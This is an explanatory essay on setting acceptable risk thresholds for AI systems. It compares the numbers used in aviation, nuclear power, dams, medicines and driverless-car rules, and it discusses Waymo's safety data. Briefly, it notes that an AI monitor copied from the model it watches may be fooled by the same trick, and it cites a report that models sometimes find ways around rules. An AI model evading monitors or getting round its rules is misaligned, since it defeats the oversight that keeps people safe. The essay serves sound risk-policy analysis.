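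Slovic and colleagues found that the number of deaths is also a poor guide to the wider damage an accident does to society. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately but transformed the industry, because people took it as a sign that experts did not understand the technology well enough. The researchers also asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. The women's ratings of suffering depended on the number of deaths, but their ratings of how worrying an accident was, and of how much effort should go into preventing another, depended on what it revealed about future danger. A bus skidding on ice reveals little, but if a new car crashes because its steering was badly designed, every car of that model may have the same fault.

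Many AI failures are like a steering fault shared by a whole fleet of vans, because every copy of a system has the same weaknesses. One death from a shared fault could justify taking the whole fleet off the road, even if one death in a crash on an icy corner would not.

### Unequal harm and violated rights

A low average error rate can conceal a much higher rate for some groups. Suppose a diagnostic tool is wrong for 1% of patients overall, but for 5% of a minority who make up a tenth of patients. Its error rate for everyone else is then about 0.6%. It seems sensible to set a limit for each group as well as for the average. But if doctors without the tool would misdiagnose 8% of the minority, withdrawing it for exceeding the limit would hurt the people the limit is meant to protect. The regulator should therefore also ask how each group would fare without the tool, and whether the developer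 could cheaply improve it for the worst-served patients.

Sometimes one group carries the risk and another gets the benefit. *Can AI be Consentful?* gives the example of a medical AI trained on records from public hospitals in poorer areas and then used by private hospitals to treat richer patients. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, similarly found that the people most vulnerable to AI risks differ from those responsible for preventing them. Air passengers and patients taking medicines also rely on others to prevent harm, but mandatory standards and liability laws help protect them. The survey describes comparable protections for AI as new or missing.

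The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld takes the principle that safety matters more than money to mean that potential victims' safety should count for more than the ordinary economic interests of people who impose a risk on them without their consent. In the break-even formula, this means giving *H* extra weight. If a harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, doubling its weight raises the required likelihood of good behaviour from 99% to about 99.5%.

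Some harms also violate rights. If a face-recognition system leads police to arrest an innocent person, slightly shorter airport queues for millions of others do not seem to justify that harm. Domino and Weedon argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that treating AI risk as a technical problem pushes aside questions of rights, accountability and remedy.

Rights cannot rule out every risk. An encyclopedia article, *Risk Ethics*, says that a one-in-ten chance of running over a pedestrian is unacceptable, while one in a billion is fine. According to *Absolutist AI* (2023), banning only actions that are certain to kill would allow far too much, and banning any risk of killing would forbid even small, reasonable risks. The limit must lie between the two, but Hansson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, sees no way to derive it from theories of rights. Rights are more useful for showing what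 people should get besides a low error rate, such as an explanation, an appeal and compensation.

### Misuse and novelty

Suppose one chatbot mistakenly tells a patient to take a fatal dose of a drug, and another tells a poisoner how much to use. The poisoning seems worse because somebody intended it, but the poisoner also carries much of the blame. *Contractualism and risk imposition*, an article on the ethics of risk, discusses a principle that gives moral weight to the aims an action is consistent with, whatever the person intends. Under this principle, a developer who takes precautions could release a chatbot while foreseeing some misuse, since the release is consistent with wanting nobody to get hurt.

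Death is as bad for a victim of misuse as for any other victim, so a difference in blame is a weak reason to accept more deaths from misuse. Misuse matters more when estimating the risk than when setting the standard. Attackers look for weaknesses and share them, so ordinary tests may underestimate the risk. However, a poisoner who asks a chatbot for a lethal dose might easily have found it elsewhere, in which case the chatbot added little to the danger.

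A new system may also be more dangerous than its test results suggest. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats uncertainty as part of risk, alongside the expected severity of the harm. Hansson adds that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk.

The best objection to raising the threshold for novelty is that it can count the same doubt twice, because doubt about the tests already lowers the estimated likelihood of good behaviour. *Risk within Reason* argues that society already gives too much weight to hard-to-estimate risks from frontier technologies, which may protect older, more dangerous technologies from competition. Unfamiliarity also fades with time. Nuclear power stood out as an unknown risk in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 items. Novelty is therefore a better reason for a gradual release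 and a date for reviewing the rules than for a permanently stricter threshold.

### When may one person put another at risk?

The break-even calculation assumes that all harms and benefits can be measured on one scale, that a risky choice is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, and that it makes no difference who gains and who loses. Under these assumptions, a risk is acceptable whenever the total expected benefits exceed the total expected harms.

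Hansson argues that it matters who is harmed. In his example, a factory has a serious gas leak that only one person can repair. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying, for an expected ten deaths. Minimising expected deaths would mean sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse because sending him would be unfair. Refusing would place a heavy burden on the neighbours, but the example shows that two options can differ morally in ways that total expected harm leaves out.

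Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what could override it. He doesn't think a benefit to somebody else is enough. But if every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, almost all driving would have to stop, because a stranger's car journey endangers pedestrians and does nothing for them. Most people do gain from a system in which everyone may drive, so he allows risks that belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. That condition alone would permit a society where one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside that society, so his final rule also requires the system to be equitable.

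Under this rule, the company running the delivery vans would have to show that pedestrians also get a fair share of the advantages. It is less clear how large the "system" is. If it includes all uses of AI, a developer could defend almost any product by pointing to medical advances made with other products. Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it would need a narrower definition of "system" before a regulator could use it.

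According to contractualism, which is associated mainly with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is right if it can be justified to every individual. People can object only on their own behalf, which means that many small complaints cannot together outweigh a large one. The right choice is the one that leaves the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints by each person's prospects before the action or by the outcome.

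Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the rankings are:

| Vaccine | Adding up | Prospects beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: every child survives with one paralysed leg | Worst | Second | Best |
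| 2: each child has a 0.1% chance of dying | Joint best | Best | Joint worst |
| 3: 1,000 known children die, the rest are unharmed | Joint best | Worst | Joint worst |

Vaccines 2 and 3 lead to the same expected number of deaths, but only vaccine 2 is in every child's interest beforehand. Similarly, a diagnostic tool that fails one patient in 1,000 at random might be justifiable to everyone, while a tool that always fails the same identifiable group might not be.

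Rüger objects that the answer can then depend on ignorance. Suppose doctors have tested the children and know that vaccine 3 will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but have lost the records showing which ones. Each child's prospects are now as good as with vaccine 2, so the vaccine becomes acceptable even though the same number will die. For AI, this would reward a developer for not checking which groups its system fails. Frick's defence relies on justifiable limits on what people should spend to find out more, but those limits would not excuse a developer who skipped a cheap test. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* also objects that judging by prospects cannot explain why people harmed by a socially useful risk should receive compensation.

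Judging by outcomes avoids these problems but can be far too strict. In a service with a billion requests a day, somebody will almost certainly die eventually, even if the risk per request is tiny. That person's complaint would outweigh any number of smaller benefits to others. Prospects are therefore the better starting point for a threshold, as long as developers look for groups with worse prospects and compensate the people they harm.

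### Which benefits can justify a risk?

Contractualists would save one person from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a headache. Adding up the harms favours preventing the headaches once there are enough of them. An AI assistant that saves one minute for each of 500 million people saves about 950 years in total, but it would be strange to treat this as equivalent to saving several lives.

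People risk their lives for small conveniences, for example by driving to a shop when they could walk. A trivial benefit can justify a tiny risk to the person who enjoys it, or a risk that people impose on one another for similar benefits. Such a benefit is a much weaker reason to endanger someone who gets nothing in return. An urgent benefit, such as treatment for a dying patient, can justify a greater risk, but only if there is no safer way to provide it.

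*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. A patient who chooses an experimental treatment has all three roles. There is more reason for someone outside the company to set the threshold when a company decides to use an AI system and keeps the benefit while other people bear the risk.

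### Two tools with the same error rate

Suppose a cancer-detection tool misses 5% of cancers and a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants. A missed cancer can kill, while a rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere, so the size of the harm favours a stricter limit for the cancer tool. But the patients who bear the risk also benefit from the tool. If the hospital's doctors would miss 10% of cancers without it, the tool halves the risk of a missed cancer, and more patients would die if the hospital refused to use it. The hospital could reasonably accept the 5% for now, after checking that the misses are not concentrated in one group of patients.

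Applicants usually have no say in whether an employer uses the hiring tool, and most of the benefit goes to the employer. They may never find out that it made a mistake. The same people can also be wrongly rejected repeatedly. If 20 employers each wrongly rejected 5% of suitable applicants independently, a suitable applicant who tried all 20 would be wrongly rejected once on average. If all 20 used the same tool and it marked her down for a gap in her CV, she could be rejected every time. A regulator could therefore allow the cancer tool with a 5% error rate but refuse the hiring tool at the same rate until applicants could appeal to a person and employers had checked who was being turned away.

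## How did aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries choose their numbers?

Regulators chose acceptable failure rates for aircraft, reactors and dams decades before anyone had to choose one for an AI system. Their figures are less precise than they look, because most come from a few lines of arithmetic and a judgement about which existing risk makes a fair comparison.

### One in a billion flight hours

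The best-known figure comes from aviation, where each catastrophic failure condition on a large passenger aircraft should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft.

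British officials worked out the figure while certifying Concorde in the 1960s and writing the general rules that followed. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out their reasoning in *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

1. There was about one severe accident per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. The systems of a new aircraft should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours.
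3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check this total was impractical. The officials assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one in a billion.

None of the inputs was exact. The 10% was a rough estimate, and *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, describes the assumption of 100 failure conditions as arbitrary. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives a different baseline, about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, and presents the target as an attempt to improve on it. Holding systems to that rate would have given a limit of four in a billion.

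The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet. A hundred such conditions would cause about nine catastrophes.

Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
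|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step cuts the allowed probability by a factor of 100. Under the break-even formula, this implies that each level is roughly 100 times as bad as the one before.

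The regulations express these limits in words. In both the US and Europe, a manufacturer must show that any catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable" before the regulator will certify the design. The one-in-a-billion figure is guidance on what that phrase means, and the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times as high. But a good calculation is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

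The regulations also say that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European regulator EASA, adds a rule for pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden for several flights. The chance that the hidden fault is present must not exceed one in 1,000, and once it is present, the chance of catastrophe must be no more than about one in 100,000 per hour. These rules protect passengers when the probability estimates are wrong.

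Aviation's numbers work only if the manufacturer puts each failure in the right category. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led software to push their noses down repeatedly. Boeing had not classed a malfunction of that software as catastrophic, and had let the software rely on a single sensor. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of industries for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, adds that Boeing had not shared critical information about the risks.

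### Britain's three bands

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion, and thought people had too little information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety. HSE responded with a document on nuclear power stations. It later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses.

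The approach sorts risks into three bands according to a person's chance of being killed in a year:

| Band | Workers | Public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Between the limits | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
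| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Below about 1 in a million | Maintain the usual precautions |

HSE looked at the risks people ran in everyday life, including traffic accidents. In the 1980s about 5,000 people a year died on the roads of Great Britain, or roughly one in 11,000, which is close to HSE's upper limit for risk to the public. The figure is now about 1,600 a year, or one in 40,000, so the same comparison would give a limit about four times as strict.

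The upper limits apply to a person's total risk from the work, not to each hazard separately. If a factory has 20 independent hazards and each has a one in 2,000 chance per year of killing the same worker, every hazard looks tolerable, but the worker's total risk is about one in 100 per year. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain that engineers can easily misuse the bands.

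A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. English courts established this test in a 1949 case about a miner killed underground.

Suppose a chemical plant has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten workers. A new valve would cut the chance to one in 100,000. Over the plant's remaining 30 years, the valve would prevent an average of 10 × 0.00009 × 30 = 0.027 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the valve's benefit is £54,000.

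A valve that costs £150,000 and brings a benefit worth £54,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the gross disproportion test, the operator might have to spend up to five times the benefit, or £270,000, and so would have to buy the valve. A valve costing £2 million would fail both tests. HSE has no fixed multiplier but expects a larger one for greater risks. Geistfeld's proposal to give extra weight to potential victims' safety would have a similar effect.

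HSE inspectors check these judgements when they assess a plant's safety case, and can take enforcement action if the operator has done too little. A separate regulator can refuse or withdraw a nuclear site's licence. HSE doesn't expect operators to remove every risk. EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks* quotes the official who launched the general framework as saying that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated".

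### A thousandth of other risks

In 1986, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published safety goals that compared the risk of death from reactors with the risk from other causes. The goals were based on the principle that a nuclear plant should not add significantly to the risks people living nearby already face. The NRC took "significantly" to mean more than 0.1%.

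For people living close to a nuclear plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. At the time, other accidents killed about five Americans in 10,000 each year, so the limit was about one in 2 million a year. A second goal applies the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer, which killed about two people in 1,000 each year, so that limit was about two in a million a year.

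The NRC chose 0.1% because it thought people would have no special reason to worry about a risk so small. This is a value judgement, and the mortality figures cannot show that 0.1% is better than 1% or 0.01%. The NRC also wanted nuclear power's risks to society to be comparable to or lower than those of other ways of generating electricity, which takes account of what people would use instead.

Deaths from reactor accidents are too rare to count, so engineers work with events that come earlier in an accident. Behrens and Özcan give limits of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for damage to the core and one in a million for a large release of radiation. At the first limit, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one case of core damage about once a century. The 1986 goals guide the NRC's decisions but are not licence conditions, although Behrens and Özcan describe these figures as requirements.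 The NRC's legal power comes from its detailed regulations and from the licence that every operator needs.

### Reading a dam curve

The US Congress passed a dam safety law in 1978 after several failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that built Teton, now has guidelines that require a lower probability of failure for dams whose failure would kill more people. It applies them to its own dams, so it both sets the limit and decides whether it has met it.

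The guidelines take the form of a chart. The horizontal axis shows how many people would die if the dam failed, and the vertical axis shows the chance of failure in a year. Each step along either axis is a factor of ten. Engineers plot the dam as a point, and a point above the line is a strong reason to reduce the risk. For dams that would kill up to ten people, the line is flat at one in 10,000. After that it slopes down:

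| Deaths if the dam fails | Highest annual chance of failure | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |

A dam that has a one in 50,000 chance of failing each year and would kill 200 people is above the line, which allows only a one in 200,000 chance of that many deaths. Strengthening the dam would move its point down, while sirens and an evacuation plan could move it to the left. If they reduced the deaths to 20, the dam would be below the line, even though it would be just as likely to fail.

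The sloping part of the line gives no extra weight to large disasters, because average deaths per year stay the same along it. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants do give them extra weight, by requiring a probability 100 times lower for ten times as many deaths. They allow a probability of at most one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills at least ten people, and one in 10 million per year for an accident that kills at least 100.

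Countries also set the line at different heights. Britain's HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its probability is above one in 5,000 per year. The US Bureau of Reclamation sets its line at one in 50,000 per year for a dam failure that kills 50.

### Medicines without a fixed number

Drug regulators decide whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for particular patients, and have no single limit on how many people it may harm. Behrens and Özcan describe this approach in the US, Denmark and Japan. The manufacturer must present evidence from clinical trials. The US regulator also sets upper limits for some side effects. Companies and regulators keep collecting reports of harm once patients start using the drug, and the regulator can withdraw its approval.

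Thalidomide shows why a single number for acceptable risk would not work. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness in the 1950s and 1960s, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The scandal led many countries to tighten their drug laws. But the US regulator later approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer, with strict measures to prevent pregnancy. The drug was still as dangerous to a foetus, but its benefit was now much larger and far fewer foetuses were exposed.

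### Can AI regulators copy these methods?

Behrens and Özcan argue that AI should follow these industries, where a public body decides how much risk is acceptable and companies must prove that they meet the standard. In late 2024, they found that AI companies were instead setting their own limits, and that governments could test a model only if its developer agreed. They note that several industries got strict rules only after a disaster, and see no reason for AI rules to wait for one.

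*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine probability estimates with guarantees about particular dangers. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. A reactor must be able to cool its core after a major pipe breaks, even if the most important safety system fails at the same time.

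The US Navy's submarine programme relies least on probabilities. It does not accept them as evidence when certifying that a submarine can stay watertight and recover from flooding, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead provide measurements, test results and records. They use probability estimates only for unfamiliar hazards, such as fires in new lithium-ion batteries. An industry can therefore be very strict without a numerical threshold if it can test the properties that safety depends on.

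Touzet and colleagues conclude that the worst AI risks need firm guarantees too, and that the probability of some harms "must be zero". That is stricter than the standards in the industries they studied. A reactor that can withstand a broken pipe still has some chance of a meltdown, and the NRC set a goal for that chance. A closer equivalent to those standards for AI would be a rule that no single failure, such as one user getting past one filter, may lead to a catastrophe.

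Even this would be hard to guarantee. Touzet and colleagues point out that engineers cannot list everything a general-purpose model might do, that models sometimes find ways around rules, and that nobody can safely test a real loss of control. They call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

The main case against copying numerical limits to AI comes from *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members would have to meet them. The paper argues that the aviation industry can use such limits because it has accident data and understands how aircraft fail. The most capable AI models have no comparable record, may fail in new ways, and interact with society in ways that are hard to model. The Forum therefore prefers capability thresholds for now, though it thinks risk thresholds could become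 a better basis for decisions if risk estimates improve.

This objection applies more to checking a limit than to choosing one. The officials who certified Concorde used a rough accident rate for other aircraft and a guess about the number of failure conditions. The NRC based its goals on ordinary accidents and cancer, not on a history of reactor disasters. A government could do the same for AI. Using the NRC's original baseline, a rule that AI may add no more than 0.1% to Americans' risk of accidental death would allow about 170 deaths a year in a population of 340 million. Showing that a model met the limit is a separate problem (see "Can anyone show that a system meets the threshold?").

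Nuclear engineers also found a way to estimate risks without many accidents to learn from. In 1975 a US study of reactor safety combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate the chance of a major accident. But AI models do not have separate parts with known failure rates. The calculation can also greatly underestimate the risk when failures share a cause. If two safeguards each fail one time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in a million. But if the first safeguard is an AI model and the second is a copy of it used as a monitor, the same trick might fool both, and the chance of both failing could be close to one in 1,000.

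Aviation is also a poor comparison for AI misuse, because its one-in-a-billion limit covers faults and not sabotage. Cybersecurity is a closer comparison. Touzet and colleagues report that many companies keep security breaches secret, and that past data soon goes out of date because attackers adapt to new defences. Security teams often score how severe a weakness is without estimating how likely anyone is to exploit it, much as AI developers do with capability thresholds.

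The Forum's objection is much weaker for AI systems with a narrow purpose. Driverless cars build up evidence over millions of miles, and a hospital can compare a diagnostic tool's results with later diagnoses. Regulators could approve such a tool for particular patients and keep monitoring it, as they do with medicines. This would be harder for a chatbot, because the same model may draft a letter for one person and give medical advice to another.

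The duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) may be easier to borrow for the most capable models than a number. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* says that the three bands can apply even to risks that nobody can quantify. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* directs its ALARP guidance at unusual activities without established good practice and at activities that could cause a disaster, and advanced AI fits both descriptions.

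Suppose an extra monitoring system would cost a developer £1 million a year and guard against a disaster that would kill 1,000 people. At £2 million per life, preventing the disaster is worth £2 billion, so the system is worth buying if it cuts the annual chance of disaster by at least one in 2,000. If the developer must spend up to ten times the benefit, it would have to buy the system for a cut of at least one in 20,000. The regulator would need to know whether the system was likely to reduce the risk by that much, but not what the total risk was.

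The largest risks are the hardest to fit into existing methods. Extending the Bureau of Reclamation's line to 8 billion deaths would allow a chance of about one in 8 trillion per year, whereas Jones's models sometimes found a risk of several percent acceptable. Part of the gap comes from extending the line far beyond the number of deaths a dam could cause. The line also doesn't depend on how useful a dam is, while Jones counts huge gains in wealth and lifespan in AI's favour. A regulator who applied the line to AI would be assuming that no benefit could justify a higher risk, and one who used Jones's figures would be relying on benefits that may never arrive.

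## Must an AI system do better than the people it replaces?

People already drive cars, so a driverless car can be judged against a human benchmark and accepted if it drives at least as well as a person. Regulators had no such benchmark for dams and reactors, which do jobs that no person does, so they compared them with other hazards. The break-even formula gives the same answer as the human benchmark when the stakes are equal and a person would otherwise do the task. The human benchmark is also easy to explain and doesn't require putting a price on a life.

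### Which people?

The difficulty is deciding which people to compare the system with. In a hypothetical country, careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one serious crash per million miles. Drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover the other 10% and have 11 per million, so the average is two. A driverless car with 1.5 serious crashes per million miles has 25% fewer than the average driver but 50% more than a careful one. If it took over a random mix of journeys, serious crashes on those journeys would fall by a quarter, but they would rise by half if it carried only people who would have driven carefully.

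In medicine, an AI system might be compared with a family doctor or with a specialist whom many patients never see. The people being replaced may also have help, since many new cars brake automatically and many radiologists use AI. A system that does better than an unaided person may therefore still do worse than the people now doing the job.

The human performance used as a benchmark for AI can fall as well as rise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres before and after they started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which they found a growth of a kind that can become cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. But if AI does weaken people's skills, a regulator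 who measures them afterwards will set too low a standard for the next system.

An AI system can also do better than people on average while leaving some groups worse off. If driverless cars cut injuries to people in vehicles from 80 a year to 40 but raised injuries to cyclists from 20 to 30, total injuries would fall by 30% even though injuries to cyclists rose by 50%.

### Careful and competent drivers

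Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The government published a draft of the principles in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to BIBA (2026), a trade body for insurance brokers, the consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and Parliament should receive the final version in 2027.

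The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier offered three options for how safe self-driving vehicles should be: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. In a later consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

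The Act would allow a stricter standard, but the draft sets one equivalent to careful and competent drivers. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would go beyond international ones and delay vehicles that could save lives. In June 2026 the UN adopted an international regulation that, according to UN News (2026), requires automated driving to match or exceed that of a competent human driver.

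The government also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, local police records are unreliable, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. These objections are mostly about the difficulty of checking a target rather than whether it would be the right standard.

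The draft has ten principles, such as responding to hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with emergency services. The government expects that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as those drivers. But good behaviour in some situations is weaker evidence of overall safety for a machine than for a person. An examiner can assume that someone who handles a roundabout well will also recognise a horse, but a driverless car might handle the roundabout perfectly and fail to recognise the horse. Ministers will therefore need the annual safety monitoring that the Act also requires.

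The phrase "careful and competent" doesn't specify a level of skill either. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining such a driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner, a standard closer to expert skill.

The British draft addresses fairness between groups by telling developers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The cyclists in the invented example would have a strong complaint under this principle, though the word "disproportionate" could allow small increases.

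### One death in ten million hours

Under the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), each manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria. It must take into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art, where such information is available. A footnote suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

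This happens to be the rate that the Concorde officials allowed for severe accidents caused by all of an aircraft's systems together. At this rate, a fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, each driving 3,000 hours a year, could cause three deaths a year. If the robotaxis average 30 miles an hour, the rate is one death per 300 million miles. Traffic in Great Britain covers roughly 200 million miles for each road death, so the limit is slightly stricter than the British average.

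Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, says that the figure comes from overall EU accident data and does not take careful drivers into account. It adds that manufacturers may allow for people's low tolerance of crashes by driverless vehicles, and that raising the criteria over time may be good practice.

ETSC, a European road-safety group, objected to a draft of the rules because it let manufacturers decide how safe their own vehicles should be. The objection is a good one because manufacturers bear only part of the harm from a lax limit, although an approval authority still has to accept their evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly for automated parking, and left the footnote and the manufacturer's role unchanged.

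### Waymo's record

The best evidence on whether driverless cars can meet a human benchmark comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas it analyses. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

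| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

The first two rows of counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages. The intervals come from a simple calculation using the counts and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for errors in the human figures. On these numbers, Waymo is far safer than the average driver, and no group of road users in the table is worse off.

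The average crash rate includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. To match an 82% reduction, sober, attentive drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver. Drivers of newer cars are another possible benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars with driver-assistance technology. Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from newer vehicles.

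An independent study reached a similar result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After excluding incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, researchers found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage, so these results do not show that driverless cars in general are safe.

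Other critics question how far the figures apply to other conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older versions drove many of the miles. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so at that rate, human drivers would average only three or four deaths in 271 million miles (see "Can anyone show that a system meets the threshold?").

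Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. The state called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard", though nobody was hurt and the cars could still use other streets. Waymo had already changed its system after similar incidents in May.

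The ban is compatible with the crash figures, because a car can crash far less often than the average driver and still fail at something almost every careful driver can do. Two of Britain's draft principles cover roadworks and instructions from emergency services, so the same incidents would count against a vehicle there too. Requiring both a good crash record and competent behaviour is sensible, because odd behaviour that has been harmless so far may be an early sign of a fault that every car shares.

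### Releasing cars that are only slightly safer

Waymo's cars are now much safer than the average driver, but a regulator might have to decide whether to allow another company's cars when they are only a little safer. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled this choice for the United States. It compared allowing driverless cars onto the market when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves ran the model under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them.

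In the long run, early release saved more lives in every combination, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. This is because cars that are 10% safer prevent some deaths straight away, and driving more miles gives developers more experience from which to improve them. Even if early release didn't speed up improvement, it would still save lives while developers worked on safer cars.

The model assumes that the cars replace average driving. In the invented country above, a car 10% safer than average would have 1.8 crashes per million miles, so releasing it early would cause more crashes if mainly careful drivers switched to it. This is a good reason to start with robotaxis for people leaving bars at night rather than with cars for cautious retired drivers.

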